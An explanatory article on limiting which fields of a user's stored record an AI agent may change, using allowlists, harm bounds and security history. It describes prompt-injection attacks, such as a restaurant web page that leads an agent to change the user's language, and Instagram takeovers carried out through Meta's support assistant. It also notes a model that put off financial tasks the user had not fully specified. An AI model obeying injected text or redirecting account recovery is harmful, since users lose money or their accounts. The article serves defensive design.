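# Write permissions and key allowlists for AI agents acting on stored user data

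## What it means for an AI agent to write to a user's data

A key allowlist is a list of the items in a user's stored data that an AI agent may change. The software that holds the data rejects changes to anything else. Developers use these lists because agents now manage calendars, contacts, payments and account settings, where one wrong change can make a person lose money or the account itself. Web developers widely adopted the technique after a security incident in 2012, and its reasoning comes from computer security work of the 1960s and 1970s.

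An agent here is a language model that acts by calling software tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another until it has completed the task. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a text file. The agent only reads data when it searches for and fetches the emails, but it writes data when it saves the file.

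### From a request to a changed record

Databases usually hold user data as records. A record is one user's entry and is made up of fields. Each field has a key, which is its name, and a value, which is its content. A write adds a field, replaces its value or deletes the field.

Suppose a user tells an agent to make meetings half an hour long from now on. The developer has already given the model a description of a tool that updates records, with the arguments it takes. The model responds by producing a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in those arguments:

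```
update_record(
  record  = "user-2087",
  changes = { "meeting_length": 30 }
)
```

The model has no direct access to the database. Ordinary program code receives the text the model generates, runs whatever checks the developer has built, and sends the database a command to replace the old value. The code then returns the result to the model, which generates a message confirming the change to the user.

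Fixed code has its last chance to refuse the change after the tool call and before the database command. However the model reached its decision, the code receives the proposed write as a record of keys and values, and it can easily compare those keys with a list of permitted ones. Without that check, this tool is not limited to `meeting_length`. The same call with another key would change another field, and one call can include several keys. A developer could instead build a separate tool for each field, so that the set of tools determines which fields the agent can change.

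The invented record below belongs to a user of a personal assistant. It has twelve fields.

| Key | Example value | What the value does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `language` | English | Sets the language of the agent's replies |
| `timezone` | Europe/Lisbon | Converts the times of appointments |
| `meeting_length` | 30 minutes | Sets the default length of new calendar entries |
| `dietary_needs` | Peanut allergy | Goes to restaurants and caterers with a booking |
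| `notes` | Prefers aisle seats | Holds free text that the agent saves and rereads |
| `home_address` | 14 Mill Lane | Directs deliveries and taxis |
| `trusted_contacts` | Sister, accountant | Names people with whom the agent may share information without asking |
| `mail_forwarding` | Off | Sends copies of incoming mail to another address |
| `saved_payees` | Landlord, power company | Lists the accounts that the agent can pay |
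| `login_email` | The user's own address | Receives sign-in and password-reset messages |
| `standing_instructions` | Decline meetings before 9 a.m. | Gives the agent orders at the start of every session |
| `approval_mode` | Ask before every payment | Decides which actions need the user's confirmation |

The database stores all twelve of these as key-value pairs, but other software uses their values in different ways. A wrong `meeting_length` produces a wrong calendar entry, while a wrong `approval_mode` can remove the confirmation step from every later payment. The term "reach" means everything that someone who controls the writable fields can change, directly or through later steps.

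### Mistaken, compromised and malicious agents

An agent can write the wrong data by mistake if it misreads a request or fills in the wrong argument. For example, an agent asked to book dinner for a vegetarian guest might overwrite the user's own `dietary_needs` and erase the record of the user's peanut allergy. Such errors will tend to affect fields related to the task.

An agent is compromised when an attacker steers its actions, by prompt injection or by controlling its model or software. The attacker then chooses which field the agent writes to, and will presumably choose the most useful one for the attack. The developer therefore has to plan for the most damaging field the agent can write to, even if no ordinary task would require writing to it. Such attacks are common enough that Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports on four research teams that broke AI agents within ten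 days, in one case through poisoned memory (false or harmful content that an agent stores and that affects its later sessions).

A malicious agent pursues a harmful end without an outsider steering it, for instance because its training went wrong. Like an outside attacker, it would choose which field to change, and it may know the user's record and habits better than the attacker does.

If `login_email` is not on the key allowlist, the code refuses the write without working out why the agent attempted it. The cause still matters for estimating how often bad writes will occur and which fields they will affect.

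In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This lets a stranger with no access to the user's account influence what the agent does there. For example, a user might ask for the opening hours of a restaurant whose web page ends with an instruction for AI assistants to set their user's language to French. The agent reads the page, reports the hours, and also writes "French" into `language`. The user didn't ask for this change, and the restaurant had no permission to change anything in the record.

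This can happen because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that models cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source. He coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The outcome varies from run to run, so an agent that ignored the restaurant's line yesterday may follow it today.

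Training a model to ignore all instructions in the material it reads would make it much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that a user has asked to summarize an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarizes both, so text on the page has changed what the agent did in a way that helps the user. They argue that what separates this from a harmful injection is where the text came from and how large a change it caused, and that current agents have poor information about where text came from. They also argue that a model is a weak safeguard even if it correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, because an attacker can work on the remaining 1%. Comparing a key with a list, by contrast, gives the same answer every time.

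### Allowlists, denylists and the reasons for refusing by default

Under a key allowlist, the agent may write to the listed keys, and the software refuses writes to any other key. Under a denylist, the agent may write to every key except those listed. The two can permit exactly the same writes when a developer first sets them up. For the twelve-field record, an allowlist of `language` and `timezone` has the same effect as a denylist of the other ten keys. But if a colleague later adds a thirteenth field called `recovery_phone` and updates neither list, the allowlist blocks the agent from writing to it, while the denylist allows it.

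*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which support using an allowlist. One is fail-safe defaults, an idea the paper traces to E. Glaser in 1965, which means that a system should deny access by default and identify the conditions that permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that designers of any large system will have thought too little about some objects, and that refusing access to those is safer. They add that an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while an error in a list of exclusions tends to allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, if a developer accidentally leaves `timezone` off an allowlist, the user will complain on their next trip abroad when the agent can't change it. If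 the developer leaves `mail_forwarding` off a denylist, the user may not complain until someone has been reading their mail.

The other principle is least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job needs. Refusal by default blocks writes to any key that nobody considered, and least privilege guides the choice of keys to put on the list. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it primarily to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to a mistaken agent as much as to a compromised one. It also helps with investigations, because if a strange account turns up in `saved_payees` and the agent has no permission to write there, the investigator can rule the agent out. Saltzer and Schroeder present all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that departs from one deserves a careful review but may still be sound.

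A write allowlist limits what an agent can change, but not what it can read. An agent that cannot change `home_address` may still read it and repeat it to a stranger. Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes this danger. An agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally can leak the data without changing any of it.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can request a fixed set of permissions when the user installs it. An agent's job changes with each user request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on one GitLab issue. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write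 access. No one can know the minimum permissions until the user makes a request, and often not precisely even then, because people leave details unstated.

Developers can respond by splitting the permissions into a standing list and temporary grants. The standing list is the key allowlist that applies to every task, and a temporary grant lets the agent write another key for one task or a limited time. Both restrict only keys, so a permitted key can still receive a bad value. A value rule limits what may go into a permitted field, for example by type, range, length or a fixed set of choices. Provenance is a stored record of where a value came from, such as the user or a web page. In the restaurant example, an allowlist that contained `language` would have allowed the write, and so would a value rule that accepted any real language. Only provenance would have shown that "French" came from a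 restaurant's website.

### Mass assignment and the GitHub incident of 2012

Web developers learned the value of listing permitted fields from a flaw called mass assignment. When someone submits a web form, the browser sends the server a set of keys and values. Writing code to copy each value into a record is tedious, so many programming frameworks let developers copy them all in one step. The *Mass Assignment Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives the example of a form that asks for a user ID, a password and an email address. The stored user object also has an `isAdmin` field, which marks administrators. The form does not display this field, but anyone can set it by adding it to the submitted data, because the framework copies every field it receives.

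Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, let a request update any attribute of a record by default (Willis, 2012, *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate*). It offered an allowlist of permitted attributes and a denylist of protected ones, but developers had to switch them on. An article from 2008 had already found that four of the five most popular Rails applications had this weakness.

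On March 1, 2012, a programmer named Egor Homakov asked the Rails project to make developers list the permitted attributes. Xavier Noria, a Rails developer, closed the request, writing that the consensus favoured the existing default and that securing an application was the responsibility of whoever built it. Three days later Homakov demonstrated the flaw on GitHub, a site for sharing source code that was built with Rails and hosted the Rails project. GitHub's form for updating a user's public key (a cryptographic credential, unrelated to the keys of a record) accepted a parameter it should have ignored. Homakov used this to attach a public key to the Rails organization's account, then added a harmless file to the project.

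According to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation*, the company released a fix about an hour later, at 9:53 a.m. It found that the user had compromised three accounts, two of them apparently as proofs of concept, and that the root cause was a failure to check incoming form parameters. The company also began auditing its whole codebase for other instances of the flaw.

People then argued about who should have prevented this. Noria's position had some force, since GitHub could have protected itself with existing settings, and its quick fix showed how little work that took. But as one commenter quoted by Willis observed, GitHub employed some of the most experienced Rails developers anywhere, and they had still missed it. If a team like that overlooks an optional protection, many others will too. Saltzer and Schroeder made nearly the same argument about exclusions, using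 a hypothetical designer instead of a real company.

Rails changed its default almost at once, requiring developers to list permitted attributes explicitly. Later that month David Heinemeier Hansson, who created Rails, announced in *Strong parameters* (dhh, 2012) a further revision planned for Rails 4.0. The revision moved the list from the model, which represents the stored record, to the controller, which handles each incoming request. In the announcement's example, the controller permits a person's name and age, and code that skips this step raises an error. According to the current documentation, Ruby on Rails' *module ActionController::StrongParameters*, parameters are still forbidden in mass assignment until the developer has listed them.

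Moving the list from the record to the code that handles requests turned out to be a useful precedent for agents, because the list no longer has to be the same for every caller. dhh mentions checking permissible attributes per user as one use. In the same way, a service can let a person change `login_email` on a settings page but refuse the same change from that person's agent.

OWASP's cheat sheet still offers denylists as well as allowlists, and it shows that Laravel, a PHP framework, has one setting for fields that a request may fill and another for fields it may not. OWASP's broader guidance now treats permission to change a single field as a separate subject. OWASP publishes a list of the ten main security risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call a service. The 2019 edition had separate entries for mass assignment and for excessive data exposure, which means sending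 out more fields than the recipient needs. OWASP merged the two entries in 2023. The release notes, quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, give their common root cause as failures to validate authorization at the level of an object's properties.

The merged category is API3:2023, Broken Object Property Level Authorization. An object here corresponds to a record, and a property to a field. A service can correctly check that a caller may open a record and still fail to check which fields the caller may change. The summary *API 03:2023* advises developers never to bind incoming data to internal objects automatically. It also advises them to define every parameter they expect, mark properties that callers may see but not change as read-only, and enforce those definitions while the service runs.

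An agent's tool call is the same kind of request. Homakov sent his tampered request from his own account, but after a prompt injection, the request comes from the user's own agent and carries the user's permissions. If the service checks only whether the user may change the field, it will correctly find that they may, and then carry out an attacker's instruction. It has to check separately whether the agent may change the field.

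### How researchers measure attacks and usefulness

An empty allowlist would block every useful write as well as every harmful one, so tests of a defence need to measure at least two things. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present.

Many researchers take both numbers from AgentDojo, a test suite that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, the chat program Slack, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and file storage. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 74 tools that read or change the simulated data. It also had 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing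 each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. In each case, the suite plants an instruction in something the agent will read while doing the user's task.

After a run, AgentDojo uses ordinary code to compare the simulated data before and after, and so decide whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether the attacker got what the attacker wanted. Its designers did not use a second language model as the judge, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) notes that AgentDojo contains no malicious tools, so the planted text has to get the agent to misuse the same tools that honest tasks require. This makes the benchmark a fair model of an agent with a general tool for updating records.

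The suite has grown since. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 cases in version 1.2.1, with 560 in Workspace, 144 in Banking, 140 in Travel and 105 in Slack. All of the growth is in Workspace, and some of it consists of bulk data extraction attacks from *agentdojo inspect*, a US government adaptation. Attack success rates from 2024 and 2026 therefore may not cover the same cases. Small differences in clean utility also call for caution, because each of the 97 tasks accounts for about one percentage point.

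A third measure, utility under attack, is the share of attack cases in which the agent still does the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects. *SecOPD* scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately, so one run can count as a success for both. The agent that reported the opening hours and switched the language to French would succeed at both tasks.

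Researchers also differ over what counts as a successful attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict criterion, under which the agent must complete the attacker's goal with the right arguments, and a relaxed one that also counts failed attempts. If the agent tries to change `login_email` and a key allowlist blocks the change, the attack counts as successful only under the relaxed criterion, even though the stored record is unchanged. The strict figure is the better measure of what the allowlist protects, while the relaxed figure is more informative about the model.

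In the same work, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with its default instructions, but it had often put off financial actions that the user had not fully specified. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act, so that inaction would not be mistaken for security.

*AutoDojo* (2026) shows why attack success and clean utility should be read together. It tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro on AgentDojo with and without PIGuard, a filter meant to detect injected instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases without the filter and in none with it. But the filter also cut clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of more than a third of the completed tasks. Attacks that AutoDojo generated against the filtered agent still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

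## Estimating the harm each writable field allows

An attack success rate gives equal weight to changing a user's language setting to French and stealing their account. A developer choosing an allowlist also needs to know how much harm a bad write to each field could do. Judging that harm from the field alone often gives the wrong answer, because an attacker who controls one field can use it to change others.

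### Four questions to ask of each field

A stored value has no effect until a system or person uses it, so the developer starts by finding out which ones will. Several systems may use the same field. For example, the assistant may store `home_address` to book taxis, while a payment service mails replacement cards to it.

The developer then works out what those systems or people would do with the worst value the field could hold. A bad `meeting_length` would at most fill a calendar with overlong meetings, but if `login_email` held a thief's address, the sign-in system would send the thief a way into the account.

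The harm also depends on whether the user can undo the change, and restoring the old value may not be enough. If an attacker turns on `mail_forwarding` for a day, the user can turn it off but can't get back the mail already forwarded.

Finally, the developer asks whether the user would notice the change, since the harm from a hidden one can build up for months. A user whose agent starts replying in French will notice at once. If `mail_forwarding` changes, the user's mail still arrives as usual, so nothing looks wrong. A change to `approval_mode` is also hard to spot, because the only sign is that the agent no longer asks for approval.

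The table below gives the answers to these questions for the invented record. The scores are also invented, for use in the later arithmetic, and add up to 300.

| Key | Who or what acts on it | Can the user undo the harm? | Would the user notice? | Invented score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `language` | The agent, when it replies | Yes | At once | 1 |
| `timezone` | Calendar software | Yes, apart from missed appointments | Within days | 2 |
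| `meeting_length` | Calendar software | Yes | At the next booking | 1 |
| `dietary_needs` | Restaurants and caterers | Not after an allergic reaction | Perhaps only at the meal | 6 |
| `notes` | The agent, when it rereads them | Usually | Rarely | 5 |
| `home_address` | Couriers and taxi drivers | Not always, if a parcel is gone | When a delivery goes missing | 10 |
| `trusted_contacts` | The agent, when it shares information | No | Rarely | 15 |
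| `mail_forwarding` | The mail server | Not for mail already sent on | Rarely | 40 |
| `saved_payees` | Payment software | Sometimes, through the bank | On the next statement | 60 |
| `login_email` | The sign-in system | Only by recovering the account | When locked out | 80 |
| `standing_instructions` | The agent, in every session | Not always | Rarely | 30 |
| `approval_mode` | The code that asks for confirmation | Not for actions already taken | Only by missing a question | 50 |

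The score for `dietary_needs` depends heavily on whether anyone confirms the stored value before serving food. An allergic reaction can kill, so a 6 is defensible only if restaurants always ask about allergies again. If a caterer relies on the stored value alone, the field should have one of the highest scores in the table.

### Permission and authority

Adding up the scores of the fields on an allowlist underestimates the harm if an agent can use one of those fields to affect others. In *Robust Composition* (2006), the computer scientist Mark Miller distinguishes permission, a direct right to act on something, from authority, the ability to cause an effect on it, whether directly or through someone else. In his example, Alice has permission to write to `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the user accounts on a Unix computer. Bob doesn't, but Alice writes whatever he asks her to, so he has authority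 to write to the file without having permission.

The harm an agent can do depends on its authority, but an allowlist sets out only its permissions. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro observe that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean either least permission or least authority, and that the two differ enormously. An allowlist containing only `login_email` gives the agent authority over the whole account, even though it looks strict when judged by the number of permissions.

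Miller compares several ways of checking whether Bob could ever affect some object. Looking up Bob's current permissions is trivial but unsafe, because it misses indirect routes. Calculating his true authority is intractable, because it depends on how every program involved will behave. The practical solution is to calculate a larger set of effects that certainly contains his true authority. Bob cannot cause any effect outside that set.

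How much larger the set is depends on what one assumes about the programs. The easiest method assumes that every program will pass on any access it can, which is safe but rejects many acceptable designs. Miller prefers to account for the known behavior of some trusted programs, because this gives a smaller set that is still safe. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which Miller co-wrote, later formally defined permission, authority and these limits.

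For a user record, the developer can rely on how fixed code behaves but should assume nothing about how the agent will behave. Calendar software may have permission to change hundreds of records, but if its code only uses `meeting_length` as a number of minutes, someone who controls that field can't use the software to change anything else. A developer can confirm this by reading the code, but has no equivalent way to confirm what a language model will do with the text it receives.

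### Calculating the reach

To find an allowlist's reach, the developer starts with the set of writable fields, W, and adds every field that someone who controls those fields could change without a further check. The developer repeats this step with the larger set until it adds no new fields.

```
R(0)     = W
R(n+1)   = R(n), plus every field that control of R(n)
           lets someone change without a further check
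Reach(W) = R(n), as soon as R(n+1) = R(n)

Harm  <=  sum of the scores of all fields in Reach(W)
```

The process always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one field and the record has only twelve. The hard part is finding all the routes from one field to another.

Suppose the agent may write only the first four fields: `language`, `timezone`, `meeting_length` and `dietary_needs`. None of them lets anyone change another field, so the reach is the same four fields and the harm is at most 10. If the developer adds `login_email`, the scores of the five writable fields total 90. But an attacker who controls `login_email` can request a password reset, receive the message, sign in as the user and change every other field. The reach is then all twelve fields, and the harm is at most 300.

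Other additions have effects that are easier to overlook:

| Writable fields | Direct sum | What control of them adds | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first four | 10 | Nothing | 10 |
| The first four and `notes` | 15 | `saved_payees`, through a second agent | 75 |
| The first four and `approval_mode` | 60 | `saved_payees`, without confirmation | 120 |
| The first four and `mail_forwarding` | 50 | Every other field, through a forwarded reset message | 300 |
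| The first four and `login_email` | 90 | Every other field, through a password reset | 300 |

The row for `notes` assumes that a second agent pays the user's bills, reads the notes for context and may edit `saved_payees`. An attacker could use the first agent to write a note that misleads the second. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses such links. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another when the first can write something the second reads and the possible impact is large enough. The second agent's permissions then count towards the first agent's exposure. An arrow doesn't prove that the second agent would follow the note, so this method, like Miller's larger sets, can overstate the danger.

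In the `approval_mode` row, we assume the service lets the agent add a payee if the user confirms it. If the agent can turn confirmation off, it can add payees freely. In the `mail_forwarding` row, we assume the forwarded mailbox is the one that receives reset messages. Forwarding then gives an attacker the same access as changing `login_email`, although its score is only half as high.

Password recovery by email is common enough that a developer should expect these last two routes. *Web password recovery* (2018) cites a test of 138 websites in which 92% offered it. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2024) studied the Google and Apple account settings of 185 people, drawing each account as a graph of the ways into it. A sign-in route that requires both a password and a security key is as strong as the stronger of the two,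 but if the account also offers a recovery route, the account is only as strong as the weaker route. An account that needs a security key can therefore get the lowest rating if a poorly protected email address is enough to recover it.

Access to a mailbox can also give access to the user's accounts with other companies. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, by Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, describes some accounts as particularly critical for this reason and gives email as its example. The total of 300 covers only the assistant's own record, so a developer who wants to include the user's shopping and social media accounts would have to raise the score for `mail_forwarding`.

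The sum of the scores is an upper limit on the harm only if the scores account for what an attacker could do by changing several fields together. Suppose a developer gives `saved_payees` a low score because the user confirms every payment, and gives `approval_mode` a low score because the agent can pay only the landlord and the power company. Each score seems reasonable alone, but an attacker who controls both fields can add a new account and pay it without confirmation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of individually authorized tool calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorize.

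To avoid this error, the developer can score each field by the most harm it could add, whichever other fields the attacker already controls. If the attacker gains the fields in the reach one at a time, each raises the total harm by no more than its score, so the final total can't exceed the sum of the scores.

### What counts as a further check

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, calculate a similar set for agents that earn wider permissions by performing well. They begin with the agent's initial permissions and add any permission it could qualify for by using the ones already in the set. A permission is added if at least one possible course of action would earn it, even if a well-behaved agent would never take that course. The user also sets a limit on the agent's permissions that it can't raise by performing well.

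They conclude that a check can guarantee a limit below this ceiling only if the agent cannot satisfy it alone. A person's signature, an outside evaluation or a waiting period can qualify, but a record of passed tests may not if the agent produced it.

By the same reasoning, a confirmation prompt does not count as a further check if the agent can write to `approval_mode`. For `login_email`, a service could require a code from the user's phone after every password reset. A thief with the reset message would then still be locked out, so the bound would fall from 300 back to 90. This works only if the agent cannot change the phone number that receives the code.

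Zhang and Zhang also explain that no general method can calculate exactly what an agent could bring about, because some agents can run any program and the workings of outside services are hidden. A developer who is unsure whether one field leads to another should therefore assume that it does. The agent may lose a useful permission if that assumption is wrong, but leaving out a real route means the actual harm can exceed the calculated limit.

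### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send recovery messages to their own email addresses. Meta had introduced the assistant in March to "resolve account issues from start to finish", including password resets, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The article credits 404 Media with first reporting the attacks.

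Krebs on Security (2026) described the sequence on June 1, based on a video the attackers had posted. An attacker requested a password reset for someone else's account, chose to chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker set a new password.

Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 in Maine, in its entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). According to the entry, the breach began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31, more than six weeks later. The true number of people affected may be lower. Meta counted people whose passwords the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in), and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter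 to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the count for that state as an upper bound because some of the people who signed in may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reports the same caveat about the total.

In its letter, Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate piece of code. That code failed to check that the address the requester gave matched the one on the account, so the system sent a reset link to whatever address it received. Meta lists direct messages, dates of birth and linked accounts among the data intruders could have seen.

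This description differs slightly from the one in the video. Krebs on Security describes an assistant that linked a new address to the account, which is a write to a login field. Meta describes a reset message that went to the wrong address, which might not have changed any stored field beforehand. The owner lost the account either way, but an allowlist that protected only the stored address would not have stopped the attack Meta describes. A developer should treat a tool that can send a reset message to any address as having write access to `login_email`.

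People also disagreed about whether Meta had fixed the problem. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday, June 1 that it had. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that on Tuesday more users said they had lost their accounts, and members of the attackers' Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* included a claim that Meta had only removed a button from the app. It also quoted Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for finding unreleased features in apps, as saying that an account with two-factor authentication had been taken over.

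Meta said in its letter, dated that Friday, that it disabled the tool and removed the faulty code on the day it identified the attacks. It also said that intruders could sign in only where two-factor authentication was off, and the attackers had said the same, according to Krebs on Security. Some of the later reports may have been prompted by the password-reset emails Meta was sending to affected users that week as part of its clean-up. Those emails would not explain a continuing takeover of a protected account, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the later losses had the same cause.

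These takeovers were possible because the system didn't check that the person asking owned the account, and because an AI agent could change where login messages went. Either failure would be dangerous alone. Even if Meta had checked ownership, a prompt injection during a real owner's session could still have redirected a reset message. If Meta had instead stopped the agent from changing where login messages went, a stranger could still have posed as the owner but could not have used the agent to take over the login.

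In its letter, Meta promises to fix the ownership check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery systems, but it doesn't propose any limit on what the assistant may change. A recovery tool has to be able to start a password reset, but the assistant only needs to make the request. Hard-coded logic can then send the reset message to the address already on the account. A user who has lost access to that address would need another route, with stronger proof of identity.

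### The confused deputy

The Instagram attackers were not permitted to redirect another person's login messages, but the assistant was, and they got it to do so for them. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler wrote the debugging output over it, and the billing information was lost.

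According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources. It used the company's authority to write statistics, and it should have used only the user's authority to write debugging output. But it had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority a given write relied on. Hardy also notes that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became dangerous only when someone later gave the compiler a new permission for another purpose.

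In Hardy's solution, the user hands the compiler a capability, which identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would then need no general permission to open files by name. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names, so the program needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs access to nothing else.

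*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out another difference between agents and Hardy's compiler, besides agents' unpredictability and exposure to prompt injection. With agents, authority may pass through several people, agents and services before anything happens. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only gave it permission to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

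One way to prevent these attacks is to check each request against the permissions of the user who made it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent uses its access on behalf of a user who lacks that access. For example, an employee who can't view the personnel database might ask an agent that can for everyone's salary, and checking the employee's permissions would block the request.

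That check doesn't protect a personal assistant from prompt injection, because the injected request runs with the user's own permissions. But if the agent can't write to `login_email`, an attacker can't use the agent to change it.

### What the bound covers and what it leaves out

The harm bound holds whether the agent is mistaken, compromised or malicious, because the argument for it doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do. The code that enforces the allowlist limits the agent's own writes to W. Any other field that changes as a result, whether directly or through a chain of changes, must have changed by routes the developer followed when calculating the reach, so it is in the reach as well.

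Zhang and Zhang prove a comparable result for agents whose model, memory and tools may all be hostile. Their proof assumes that a monitor checks every protected action, that the agent cannot alter the monitor, and that no action has effects beyond those the monitor checked. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, applies similar reasoning to models that an attacker has tampered with. Whether a prompt injection or a hidden backdoor leads the model to propose a tool call, the code that checks the call can reject it in the same way.

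The choice of model still affects how often an agent attempts an unauthorized action. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models that were given malicious instructions as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60% of the time, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Switching from a typical cheaper model to a typical flagship would therefore cut attempts to about a third, but it wouldn't change the bound on harm. An agent that merely makes mistakes will usually do far less harm than the bound allows.

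The bound leaves out harm that involves no change to the record, such as a leaked `home_address`, and Zhang and Zhang exclude leaks from their guarantee too. Harm from reading counts if a write made the reading possible. For example, the score of 80 for `login_email` can include the harm from a thief reading private messages after taking over the account.

Agents can also do harm through tools that don't write to the record. An assistant with an empty allowlist could still pay the rent ten times, cancel a flight or send the user's employer an insulting email. The developer has to estimate the harm from those tools separately.

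## Choosing which fields the agent may change

A harm bound measures how much damage an allowlist could lead to, but a developer can't choose a list by its bound alone. An empty list has a bound of zero, but an assistant using it can't even save a new time zone. The developer wants to include the fields the assistant needs for its work, except those that could do too much damage for the convenience they offer.

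### From tasks to a list

The developer starts by listing the agent's tasks and, next to each one, the fields that must change to complete it. Many fields won't appear on the list, because most tasks only read the record. The agent reads `saved_payees` to pay the rent, `home_address` to order a taxi and `dietary_needs` to book a table, and it needs no write permission for these tasks. Paying a new plumber does require permission to change `saved_payees`, because the plumber isn't listed there yet.

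The developer then lists every field that at least one task needs to write. For a general assistant, this list may include the whole record, since a user could ask to change anything in it. Most of the selection therefore happens in the final step, when the developer removes or restricts any field whose reach is out of proportion to its usefulness.

The table below applies these steps to the invented record. The number of uses, also invented, is how often one user would ask for such a change in ten years. The harm column gives the bound on harm if the agent could write only that field, including harm from anything the agent could change through that field.

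| Key | A task that needs the write | Uses in ten years | Harm bound alone | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `language` | "Talk to me in Portuguese" | 10 | 1 | Write freely |
| `timezone` | "I'm in Tokyo until Friday" | 100 | 2 | Write freely |
| `meeting_length` | "Make meetings half an hour" | 50 | 1 | Write freely |
| `dietary_needs` | "I've stopped eating meat" | 40 | 6 | Write freely |
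| `notes` | "Remember that I like aisle seats" | 1,500 | 65 | Write as labelled text |
| `home_address` | "We've moved house" | 2 | 10 | Ask the user |
| `trusted_contacts` | "You can tell my brother my plans" | 20 | 15 | Ask the user |
| `mail_forwarding` | "Forward my mail while I'm away" | 10 | 300 | Ask the user |
| `saved_payees` | "Pay the new plumber" | 40 | 60 | Ask the user |
| `login_email` | "I've changed email provider" | 1 | 300 | Never write |
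| `standing_instructions` | "Always decline early meetings" | 50 | 30 | Never write |
| `approval_mode` | "Stop asking about small payments" | 10 | 110 | Never write |

Dividing each field's harm by its number of uses gives a rough figure for the harm per useful write. This is 0.15 or less for the first five fields and 0.6 or more for the other seven, so any cut-off between those figures produces the same list, though real figures will rarely separate so clearly.

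The ratio is also misleading for fields that an agent uses very often. A business that adds a payee every working day would make about 2,500 such changes in ten years, which lowers the ratio for `saved_payees` to 0.024, close to that for `timezone`. But a thief needs only one write to add an account. The developer should also set a ceiling on the bound for the whole list and leave off any field that would push the bound above it, even one the agent would use daily.

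Sometimes the developer can keep a field and restrict its reach. `notes` has a reach of 65 points, and 60 of them come from the second agent, which pays bills and may edit `saved_payees`. The user would miss the notes badly, so it makes more sense to require the user's confirmation before any agent adds a payee. A misleading note could then lead the second agent to propose a payee, but not to add one. After this change, the developer recalculates the reach of `notes`, which falls from 65 to 5.

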